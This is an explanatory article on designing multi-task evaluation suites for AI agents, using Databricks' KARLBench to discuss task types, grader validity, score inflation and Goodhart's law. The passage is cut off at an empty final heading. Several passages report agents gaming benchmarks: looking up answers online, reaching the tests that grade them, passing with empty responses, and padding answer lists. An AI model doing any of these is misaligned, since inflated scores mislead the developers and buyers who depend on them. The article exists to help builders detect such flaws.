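# Building multi-task agent evaluation suites, and what happens when they become training targets or release gates

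## What a multi-task agent suite is and what it is used for

A multi-task agent evaluation suite tests one AI agent on several kinds of work and reports the results together. An agent here is a language model that calls a tool, such as a search engine, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or gives its answer. Companies use agents to search internal documents, write code, answer customers and draft reports. A suite helps them judge whether one agent does these jobs better than another, and whether it does them well enough, by giving a score for each kind of work and usually an overall score. Companies often then act on the scores, for instance by training the next model to raise them, after which the scores may no longer mean the same thing.

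### One task, from question to score

*KARL* (2026), the paper in which the software company Databricks introduced the six-part suite KARLBench, includes a sample question about how much a company's operating income changed, in percentage terms, from 2021 to 2022, according to its 2022 annual report. Operating income rose from $2.10 billion to $2.36 billion. Dividing the $0.26 billion increase by $2.10 billion gives 12.4%.

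Someone with the right page open could do this in a minute, but the agent has to find the page first. Databricks used FinanceBench, a public set of 150 questions about company filings, for questions of this kind. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the filings average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Databricks split its collection of filings into 53,399 single pages and gave the agent one tool, a vector search, which converts a query into a list of numbers representing its meaning and returns the pages whose own lists are closest.

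The agent might begin by searching for the company's name and "operating income 2022". The search returns up to twenty pages, or roughly 14,000 tokens of text. On average, only one or two pages in the whole collection are relevant to a given question, so the first search may well not find them. It might instead return the income of a single division, or the right table from the wrong year's report. The agent then rewords the query and searches again. Once it has both figures, it does the arithmetic and writes its answer. This whole attempt is one rollout. A second rollout of the same task can end differently because a model's output varies between runs.

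The harness is everything around the model in this story: the written instructions, the search tool, the twenty-page limit, the step limit, and the rule that the model must summarise its history when it gets too long. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. Adding a calculator to the tools might raise the score on this kind of question without any change to the model.

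The answer then goes to a grader, which can be a program, a person or another model. Databricks used a language model. It receives the question, the agent's answer and a list of "nuggets", the facts that a complete answer should contain, and judges whether the answer supports each nugget. The operating-income question has only one nugget, so the answer earns full credit or none. The part of the suite that covers one task type is called a slice, and its score is the average over its questions. With 150 questions in the slice, each is worth two thirds of a point out of 100.

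A reader cannot tell from a score of zero what went wrong. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning in Financial Document Question Answering* (2024) describes a model that had the right evidence, which showed that an expense had fallen from $21.1 million to $15.6 million. The model subtracted in the wrong order and answered 26.07% instead of −26.07%. In the operating-income task, an agent that divided by the later year's figure would answer 11.0%. An agent that made either mistake would score zero, the same as one that never found the report.

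The questions within a slice also differ. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the 141 FinanceBench questions whose source documents were still usable. It found that 47 asked for complex measures that combine several figures, while only 8 asked for the change in one figure over time, so an agent could get all 8 wrong and lose less than six percentage points.

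### Why one task type says little about another

In the finance task, the agent can stop as soon as it has the right page, but to write a report it has to keep searching. Another of the Databricks sample questions asks what evidence supports the effectiveness of mRNA vaccines against new variants of the COVID-19 virus, and no single page answers it. Questions in that slice each have about fifty relevant abstracts in a collection of nearly 27 million, and a complete answer contains about seven nuggets. An agent that stops after one excellent study will miss most of them.

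Constraint search has a single short answer, as the finance task does, but the work consists of ruling out candidates. The sample question is which Nobel physicist was born in the same city as the author of *The Trial* and later worked at the Institute for Advanced Study. The printed answer, Albert Einstein, is wrong because Franz Kafka was born in Prague and Einstein in Ulm. The mistake illustrates the difficulty, since Einstein is the first name that comes to mind and meets the other two conditions, so a searcher who doesn't check his birthplace will settle on him.

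Procedural questions call for instructions that work. One sample question is how to fix the error Python gives when it cannot find a module inside a virtual environment. A good answer is to activate the environment, check which packages it contains, install the missing one and confirm that the right interpreter is running. Correct steps can still fail in the wrong order, for example if the user installs the package before activating the environment. The information needed for the answer may also be spread across several documentation and source code files.

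The published scores support this. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 68.3 to 45.8 on constraint search and by 86.7 to 73.7 on calculation from financial reports, but trailed it by 68.2 to 72.4 on report synthesis. The report synthesis slice has only 65 questions, so the four-point deficit could be chance. The disappearance of a lead of more than 22 points is much less likely to be. The constraint search scores alone would therefore have been a poor basis for predicting the report synthesis scores.

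### From language-model suites to agent suites

Researchers were combining tests well before agents became common. The GLUE benchmark of 2018 gathered several language-understanding tests into one, and models passed the human score within a year. Models took little more than a couple of years to do the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, according to *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023). Later collections were much larger. BIG-bench, from 2022, accepted tasks from anyone, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that it has more than 200.

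Larger suites did not make results comparable, because developers often tested their models on different scenarios. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the paper's 16 core scenarios, and that some prominent models had no scenario in common. Its suite, HELM, raised the coverage to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. Where possible, HELM measured seven things for each scenario, including accuracy, robustness and efficiency.

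HELM still tested models that took in text and produced text. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models as agents in eight environments, including an operating system, a database, a card game and a shopping website. Each problem took between 5 and 50 turns. GAIA followed later that year with 466 questions for a general assistant, many of which required web browsing, files or images. Each had one short answer that a program could check. People answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins 15%, although models were by then beating people on some professional tests.

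By 2025, researchers were studying the cost and messiness of agent tests. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They also inspected the logs and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. A widely cited suite in 2026 is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, with most of the weight on work that agents do with tools.

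### Four uses of the same suite

The simplest use of a suite is to describe a system, whether for a buyer who wants to know what an agent can do or a researcher comparing this year's agents with last year's. NIST, the US standards institute, expects automated benchmarks to inform decisions about buying and deploying AI, but warns that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A reader who takes a score as a description has to assume that the tasks resemble the work in question, that nobody shaped the system around these particular tasks, and that the grader is right on the whole. Scattered grading errors do limited harm, because some raise the score and others lower it.

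Developers can also train on a suite. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Databricks trained on newly generated questions for two of its six task types, constraint search and report synthesis, and kept the other four out of training. The first round used about 7,500 questions with eight attempts at each, or about 60,000 graded attempts. A grader used for training needs to be more than mostly accurate. If it gives undeserved credit to an unusual kind of answer, one of the attempts may happen to produce that kind of answer, and training will then make it more common.

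Gaps in the tasks can do similar damage even when every grade is correct. Anthropic gives the example of a suite that checks only whether an agent searches the web when it should. Improving an agent against that suite might produce one that searches for almost everything. This can happen without training, because engineers also optimise against the suite when they rewrite a prompt, run the suite and keep the changes that raise the score.

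A team choosing between candidates, such as versions of its own agent or models from different suppliers, needs only the order of the scores to be right. A grader that gives every candidate two extra points does no harm. Errors that differ between candidates matter a great deal, because the highest score tends to go to a candidate that is both good and lucky. With twenty versions of nearly equal ability, luck may decide the winner, and the winning score will then overstate what that version can do. Picking the highest score causes this problem even if nobody alters a model.

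A company that uses a suite to decide on release relies on the absolute score. If it requires 80% on financial calculation before an agent ships, it assumes that 80% corresponds to an error rate its customers can accept, and that the score means the same this quarter as it did last quarter. Suppose the agent scores 78% on a slice of 150 questions a week before launch, which leaves it three correct answers short. The team could improve how the agent handles financial tables in general, or it could read the failed rollouts and write instructions that fix three of them. The second option is quicker, and both would produce the same 80%.

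### Goodhart's law and score inflation

Training, selection and release all reward a higher score, however it was achieved. This is dangerous because of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 described how monetary measures broke down after central banks adopted them as targets. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997. The law doesn't specify how bad the damage will be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which pushing it further harms that goal.

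Score inflation is a rise in a score that is larger than the rise in the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose an agent's score rises from 70 to 80 on the calculation slice, but only from 70 to 73 on new, equally difficult questions about filings it has never seen. Three of the ten points reflect real improvement, and seven are inflation. The term comes from school testing. In Education Week (2008), the education researcher Daniel Koretz described score inflation as better performance on familiar material but not on unfamiliar material.

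Schools supply the longest record of what happens when one test serves several purposes. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compared results on US states' own tests, which carried consequences for schools, with results on a national test that did not, and found considerable score inflation in several states. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, describes the same pattern across many studies, with scores rising on the test with consequences and rising more slowly, or not at all, on others in the same subject. He cautions that two tests never cover identical material, so a gap between their results does not by itself prove inflation.

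Neal explains that the features that make test scores comparable also let teachers coach for the test. To compare one year's pupils with the next, testers have to reuse some questions, often a fifth of the test or more, and keep the style of the rest steady. Teachers under pressure can then drill their pupils on old tests. Agent suites have the same problem, because a fixed list of tasks and a fixed grader make scores comparable across versions of an agent but also let developers tune the agent to those tasks and that grader.

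Coaching harms some uses of a test more than others. Neal gives the example of the GRE, the admission test for American graduate schools, for which many applicants practise heavily. The test can still rank applicants correctly if the stronger ones find the tricks no harder to learn than the weaker ones do. Similarly, a suite could still identify the better of two agents after both developers had tuned for it, provided they tuned about equally well, but it would be a poor guide to how often either agent fails in ordinary use.

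His remedy for schools is to run two separate tests. One stays as it is, with no consequences for teachers, and tracks achievement over time. The other is used to judge teachers, never repeats a question and varies its format as unpredictably as possible. The second test can rank pupils on a given day, but without repeated questions it probably cannot show reliably whether this year's group knows more than last year's.

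## Choosing the task types

A suite gives no information about work it does not contain, so the builder has to choose the task types before writing any questions. A workable procedure is to list the work the agent will do, group it by what makes it hard, give each group its own part of the suite, and record what the suite leaves out.

### Listing and grouping the work

The list should start from the work itself, for example from logs of real requests, because existing tests cover the world of work very unevenly. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, which hold 72,342 tasks between them, with the US government's database of occupations. They built one tree of job domains and another of skills, and had a language model assign a sample of the tasks to the branches they involved. Coverage is then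 a simple fraction:

coverage = branches that at least one task reaches ÷ all branches in the tree

Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. Adding tasks of the same kind does not increase coverage. GDPval, with 220 professional tasks, covered 47.8% of the domain tree, while WebShop, with more than 12,000 online shopping tasks, covered 8.7%.

A single task is enough to count a branch as covered, so a builder should also check how many tasks fall under each one. Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital by the same analysis but supplied only 1.4% of the examples, and legal work, at 70% digital, supplied 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to state and check. A company building its own suite will also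 tend to choose tasks it can grade easily.

Groups based on difficulty often span departments. Finding the notice period in one supplier contract and finding the leave allowance in a staff handbook are much the same job for an agent, which can stop once it has the right clause. Listing every supplier contract with a notice period under thirty days is different because the agent has to keep searching and has no obvious sign that it has finished. The two contract questions therefore belong in different slices, even though they use the same documents.

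*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes recording four things about each slice: the work activity, the setting of the test, the product the agent must deliver, and the part of the result that the grader examines. For KARLBench's finance slice, the activity is answering questions from company filings, the setting is a collection of separate pages with one search tool, the product is a short answer, and the grader checks for one required fact. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can find and calculate figures, but not that it can write an analyst's report, although both are "financial analysis".

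### The six slices of KARLBench

Databricks built five of its six slices from existing public tests and wrote the sixth, PMBench, itself. The figures below come from *KARL*, and the last two columns are averages. A passage is one searchable piece of a document, such as a page or an abstract.

| Slice | Kind of work | Questions | Passages in collection | Relevant passages per question | Facts per answer |
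|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Constraint search | 830 (230 used for scores) | 100,195 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| TREC-Biogen | Report synthesis | 65 | 26,805,982 | 50.0 | 7.1 |
| FinanceBench | Calculation from filings | 150 | 53,399 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| QAMPARI | Complete lists | 1,000 | 256,680 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| FreshStack | Technical instructions | 203 | 49,514 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| PMBench | Facts from internal notes | 57 | 3,395 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

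In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent has to find one thing from several clues. In one question, it has to find the title of a 1980s television episode in which the hero helps the police catch a smuggler who turns out to have diplomatic immunity. The other clues are that the lead actor first worked in the theatre at eight and was diagnosed with cancer between 2000 and 2010. The agent has to combine documents about the actor with documents about the programme.

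QAMPARI questions require complete lists drawn from encyclopedia text, such as the eight countries that have won the football World Cup. PMBench questions also require every matching answer, but the documents are notes on customer conversations that many product managers wrote over about two years, and some lack a company name or a date. A typical question is which customers care about governance and need a particular kind of authentication, based on conversations from three months of 2025.

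The earlier sample questions came from the other three slices: the report on mRNA vaccines from TREC-Biogen, the change in operating income from FinanceBench, and the Python error from FreshStack. FreshStack questions average 475 tokens, compared with 12 for QAMPARI, because users paste in their code and explain what went wrong.

The last two columns of the table separate deep search from wide search. In BrowseComp-Plus, about three passages lead to a single fact, and the agent gets no credit until it has put them together. QAMPARI has about one relevant passage for each fact, so the agent's score depends on how many of those passages it finds. PMBench has nearly the same ratio. TREC-Biogen is also wide, but it has seven relevant passages for each fact, so an agent can miss many of the studies and still write a complete report if the ones it reads cover all the findings.

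Deep search also takes longer. When Databricks ran its starting model on newly generated training questions, the median attempt took 50 steps for constraint search and 4 for report synthesis.

These statistics describe the search but are a poor guide to a slice's overall difficulty. FinanceBench's counts are one passage and one fact, but they leave out the arithmetic and the near-identical tables from other years that make it harder. Collection size is no better a guide. PMBench has by far the smallest collection, yet each of the ten models that Databricks tested without training them scored lower on it than on any other slice, with scores between 33 and 46.

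For QAMPARI, Databricks kept only documents that mention at least one correct answer to some question, which removes much of the irrelevant text an agent would meet in a full encyclopedia. For BrowseComp-Plus, it followed the public test's rule of indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document. Those tokens contain 86.5% of the needed evidence, so even a perfect searcher would miss some of it.

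### What KARLBench leaves out

Databricks restricted the agent to one search tool, which excluded tasks that require several tools together. It also used fixed collections instead of the live web, where pages and search results change between runs. Both choices make scores easier to compare, but the suite cannot be used to test whether an agent picks the right tool or copes with a website that has changed.

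The task descriptions also show that no slice requires the agent to act on a system by changing a record, sending a message or running the code it recommends. No slice requires it to ask the user what an unclear request means, either. A company that wants an agent to process refunds could use KARLBench to learn whether the agent can find the refund policy, but not whether it would pay the right customer the right amount.

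### Other ways to divide the work

The task types in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) follow the stages of a job. The suite, from the research institute Ai2, tests agents on scientific research with 11 benchmarks in four categories: understanding literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a whole project. In the last category, the agent has to go from an idea to a written report with code, which can reveal whether an agent that handles each stage well can also join them up. KARLBench has no comparable category. But AstaBench's literature category combines searching for papers, writing long answers, answering multiple-choice questions and filling in tables, which are difficult in different ways, so a reader has to look at the separate benchmarks to see which are hard for an agent.

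*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its 300 tasks into three groups: 161 involve operating software services, 101 involve images, video or visual output, and 38 are conversations in which a simulated user reveals what they need only when the agent asks. It then splits each group into three categories, dividing the service tasks by difficulty, the visual tasks by medium and the conversations by subject. Because these criteria differ, the nine category scores do not measure comparable skills.

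Claw-Eval reports that the best model changes from one visual category to the next, and takes this as evidence that the categories test different things. But the margins are small. On the 27 tasks that involve generating visual output with code, the leading model passed all three attempts on 9 tasks and the runner-up on 8. On the 52 video tasks, the top two models each passed all three attempts on 8 tasks and the next two on 7. The lead was more than one task only in the document and image category, where the top model passed 12 of 22 tasks and the next best passed 10.

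*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) chooses tasks by ability instead of by job. Its 37 tasks take place on simple grids and fall under navigation (8 tasks), planning (9), reasoning (8), memory (4), generalisation (3) and working with other agents (5). One fine-tuned model led the first four categories, GPT-5 mini led generalisation, and a system trained from scratch by reinforcement learning led the multi-agent tasks. Simple grids let a researcher vary one demand at a time, which is difficult with company documents. But a buyer can't tell what a memory score on a grid implies for an agent that handles insurance claims.

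### Whether a slice measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, using 29 expert reviewers. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the test was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

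Poorly chosen questions can undermine a benchmark's validity even when the ability it tests is clearly defined. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, asks builders to justify how each item gives evidence of the ability in question. It cites bias tests in which some supposed stereotypes are true statements, such as that Afghanistan borders Pakistan.

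KARLBench follows one of the review's main recommendations well by measuring the parts of a broad ability separately, but it tests each kind of work on only one subject and one collection. For example, all the report synthesis is biomedical, and all the calculation is financial. An agent with a low score on TREC-Biogen might be bad at writing reports, bad at medicine, or bad at searching 27 million abstracts. Psychologists have dealt with this problem since the 1950s by measuring each trait with several methods. A suite builder could do the same on a small scale by adding a few dozen report questions about company filings. If the agent did badly on those too, poor medical knowledge would be a less likely explanation.

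### Whether the slices measure different things

Two slices can have different names and still rank every model the same way. The usual check is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. A test should correlate strongly with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

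*AgentVQA* (2026) introduced a suite for agents that work with images. Its spatial planning tasks ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as an existing interactive test of similar skills, with a correlation of 0.895. The whole suite correlated less strongly with three more general tests, from 0.44 to 0.67.

The scores in *KARL* allow the same calculation for KARLBench. Across the ten models that Databricks did not train, the rank correlations between slices are:

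| | BrowseComp-Plus | FinanceBench | TREC-Biogen | QAMPARI | FreshStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 0.86 | | | | |
| TREC-Biogen | 0.54 | 0.37 | | | |
| QAMPARI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.79 | | |
| FreshStack | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.65 | |
| PMBench | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, with a mean of 0.59. BrowseComp-Plus and FinanceBench, the two slices with single-fact answers, correlate strongly with each other, as do TREC-Biogen and QAMPARI, which reward wide search. Correlations between the two pairs are much lower. PMBench is an exception to this pattern, since its model ranking is closer to FinanceBench's than to QAMPARI's even though its answers contain more than ten facts.

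This evidence is too weak to conclude that deep and wide search are separate abilities. Five of the ten models are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and they took the top five places on both TREC-Biogen and QAMPARI, so the agreement between those slices may reflect how one company trains its models. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.37 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, shows how badly a small sample can mislead. Two measures appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02.

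Scores can also agree because of how they are graded. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, none involving agents. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with one another. Whether two benchmarks were both graded by a language model predicted their correlation better than whether they were said to measure the same thing. KARLBench uses a language-model grader for all six slices, so some of the agreement in the table may come from the grader.

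Desai and colleagues also offer a check for a single test. They take its average correlation with tests of a rival concept and subtract its average correlation with other tests of its own concept, ignoring the signs of the correlations. A positive result suggests that the test is mislabelled. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

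Training gives more direct evidence, because it changes one thing in one model. If training on one slice raises the score on another, the two probably share a skill that training can improve. When Databricks trained a model on report synthesis alone, its score there rose from 66.0 to 85.0, while its constraint search score went from 44.7 to 42.2. Scores on the two slices had a correlation of 0.54 across the untrained models, but the gain from training did not carry over.

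### The general factor and the value of another slice

The correlations are higher still with more models and more tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, in which 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.79. Zhu then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scores per model, called factors, that could explain the observed ones. With three factors, one accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so it is only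 partly independent support.

This general factor partly reflects when models were released. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will show high correlations even if models of the same age have different strengths. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the share on four benchmarks dropped from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

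Researchers also disagree about how many smaller factors there are. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and, by Zhu's account, found eight. Zhu notes that the number depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. *APTBench* (2025) found mostly negative correlations between general tests and agent tests. That could happen if the models compared were close in overall strength, because small differences in specialisation would then determine their ranking.

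Zhu proposes two tests of whether a new slice adds anything to a suite. One removes the effect of release date and checks whether the slice separates from the general factor. The other checks whether several factors drawn from models' scores on the existing slices predict their scores on the new one better than a plain average does. Zhu applied both tests to four benchmarks of professional and agent work, which did not form a factor of their own. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in their scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain appeared with the best-fitting prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

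Adding a seventh or eighth slice will therefore usually change the ranking of general-purpose models little. But a suite has other uses, and correlation ignores the level of the scores. FinanceBench and PMBench rank the ten untrained models similarly (correlation 0.74), but scores range from 73 to 87 on FinanceBench and from 33 to 46 on PMBench. A company that dropped PMBench as redundant would lose its only warning that agents do badly on messy internal notes. A slice that looks redundant can also become informative once developers start training on related slices, because the general factor describes models as their makers released them, and training on one kind of task can raise the score for that kind alone.

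## Writing the tasks and the graders

PMBench's low scores are evidence of a weakness in agents only if the company notes contain the answers and the grader recognises correct ones. Otherwise the test is at fault. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call these requirements task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that agents with the intended ability, and only those agents, can solve the task. Outcome validity means that the grader passes every output that completes the task and no others.

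Failing either requirement can make scores too high or too low. A weak agent may solve a task through an unintended shortcut, and a strong one may fail because a document is missing. A grader may be lax enough to accept wrong answers or so strict that it rejects right answers in an unexpected form. A grader with a wrong answer key makes both errors. The printed answer to the sample question about the Nobel physicist from Kafka's home city is Einstein, so a grader using it would pass an agent that guessed Einstein and fail one that checked where he was born.

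### How large the errors can be

Zhu and colleagues turned the two requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how builders report their results. They applied it to ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure the effect of particular faults:

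| Benchmark | Kind of work | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Customer service | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Software development | The agent can reach the tests that grade it | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31 points too high |
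| WebArena | Using websites | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser part | Using a computer | Websites changed after the builders wrote the checks | 28 points too low |

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the user asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rule and refuse. But the grader checks only that the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response passes. That agent scored 38%, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. In another 2% of the tasks, the grader accepts any answer that contains the right text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes those too, for 40% in all.

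Small grading errors can also change rankings when agents' scores are close. Earlier research found that agents could pass the tests with incorrect code on 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. According to Zhu and colleagues, this put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

The largest errors in the table come from tasks in which an agent acts on a system or writes code. KARLBench has no such tasks, so its builders can concentrate on the wording of the questions, the answer keys and the grader. The checklist is most useful before release, when builders can still fix the problems it reveals. Using it to revise CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, cut an overestimate by 33 percentage points. The overestimate arose partly because the grader looked for signs of an attempted attack without checking that the attack had worked.

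A builder can also publish the completed checklist with the suite, as *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does for a benchmark in which agents try to improve scientific models. The agent being tested cannot access the final test data, and a separate agent calculates the scores. The paper lists the lack of a human comparison as the main gap.

### Testing a task before using it

Steunebrink (2026) argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* that specialists in the field should write or specify the tasks. But specialists often leave out things they take for granted. A finance expert who asks for "the change in operating income" may not notice that the answer could be in dollars or per cent. A second specialist who sees only the question is more likely to notice.

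*JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 web-page specifications from the Chinese retailer JD.com, used this kind of review. Two developers independently checked that every graded requirement followed from the written specification, that no criterion combined two requirements, and that each check would produce visible evidence. If a criterion combines two requirements and only one is met, the grader has to give either full credit or none.

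A question may also need a cutoff date. The sample question about which countries have won the football World Cup has eight names in its answer, which a new winner would make incomplete. Adding "up to the end of 2025" to the question prevents this.

The next step is to submit answers whose correct grades the builder already knows. A reference solution should get full marks, and if it doesn't, either the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. An empty answer, a plausible guess and a list of every possible answer should score low. Steunebrink includes such control submissions in the quality checks for a benchmark. They take very little work, and an empty submission alone would have exposed the 38-point error in τ-bench.

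*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, advises builders to start from existing tasks and put their effort into expertise and validation. In its example, a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra, which measure the light a material scatters. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks in each spectrum and report a ratio that indicates defects in a sample of graphene. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, reports that a script that only read off each peak's height produced the expected ratio in all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so Ghosh and colleagues added a check on the fitted values for each peak.

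A pilot run with real agents can reveal other faults. If agents keep failing the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. The logs help explain the failures. In the Hugging Face example, 11 of the 13 failures by gpt-oss-120b had no output file, and only two came from a bad fit. An engineer who saw only the score might have tried to teach the model more about fitting curves instead of first finding out why it had not saved its work. The example is small, with eight artificial spectra and three attempts at each, but missing output is easy to detect in any suite. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* (2026) describes a test of agents that use the company's software library, in which an automatic check flags runs with no text, no tool calls and no answer. Faults in the harness can also cause such runs.

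### Grading a single name or figure

A program can usually grade a task with one short answer if the builder decides in advance what counts as the same answer. In the operating-income example, the increase is 12.38% to two decimal places. If the grader accepts only the exact text "12.4%", it will reject "12.38%" and "12.4 per cent". If it accepts any number within 0.05 percentage points of 12.38, it will pass all three forms and still reject 11.0%, the result of dividing by the wrong year's income. A tolerance of 1.5 points would also accept 11.0%.

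Searching the answer for the right text is riskier. If the right figure is 12.4%, a search would accept "the change was not 12.4%" or a list of five figures that includes it. The checklist therefore recommends handling negation and preventing agents from passing by listing every possibility. A simple precaution is to ask for one final answer on a separate line and grade only that line. The question has to state this format. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which graders' unstated assumptions about format made scores 5.3% too low.

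### Nuggets and the padded answer

Answers that are lists or reports need partial credit. For QAMPARI, Databricks made each correct name a nugget. For FreshStack and PMBench, a language model split the reference answers into nuggets before the evaluation began, so every agent was graded against the same list. TREC-Biogen has several reference answers per question, so Databricks extracted nuggets from each and merged them.

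Recall is the share of the nuggets that an answer contains. Precision is the share of the answer's own items that are correct. Suppose three agents answer the World Cup question, which has eight nuggets:

| Answer | Correct countries | Wrong countries | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 75% | 100% | 86% |
| Padded | 8 | 12 | 100% | 40% | 57% |
| Nearly every country in the world | 8 | 192 | 100% | 4% | 8% |

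A grader that measures only recall prefers the padded answer to the careful one and gives full marks to the agent that listed 200 countries. F1 combines the two measures and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, which will not suit every task. A lawyer searching for every contract with a risky clause might willingly read twelve irrelevant ones to avoid missing two, but a customer asking which products are safe for an allergy needs a list with no unsafe products on it. The builder should choose the weighting to suit the user and publish precision and recall separately.

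The evaluation section of *KARL* mentions no deduction for false additions, so whether KARLBench penalizes padding depends on the grader's instructions, which differ between slices. Anyone who runs the suite can test this by submitting the padded list and checking whether it scores 100%. The constraint-search slice needs the same test, with an answer that names five candidates, one of them correct.

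False additions are harder to count in a report because a statement that matches no nugget may still be true. A report on mRNA vaccines might make 30 statements, of which six cover six of the seven nuggets, 21 are true but not on the list, and three are false. Its recall is 86%. Dividing the six matches by 30 would give a precision of 20% and penalize the agent for 21 true statements. The correct precision is 27 out of 30, or 90%, but to find it the grader has to check every statement against the documents. This takes far more work than looking for seven facts, so builders may be tempted to measure only recall. They can reduce the work by checking a random sample of statements from each report.

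The score also depends on how the builder divides an answer into nuggets. In PMBench's sample answer, two customers raised concerns about access controls, audit logging and the separation of environments. The builder could write five nuggets, one for each customer and one for each concern. An answer that named both customers but only one concern would score three out of five, or 60%. If both customers had raised all three concerns, the builder could instead write six nuggets, one for each pairing of customer and concern, and the same answer would score two out of six, or 33%. Pairings are better if the user needs to know who said what, since separate nuggets would give full credit to an answer that attributed concerns to the wrong customers.

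### Rubrics for procedures

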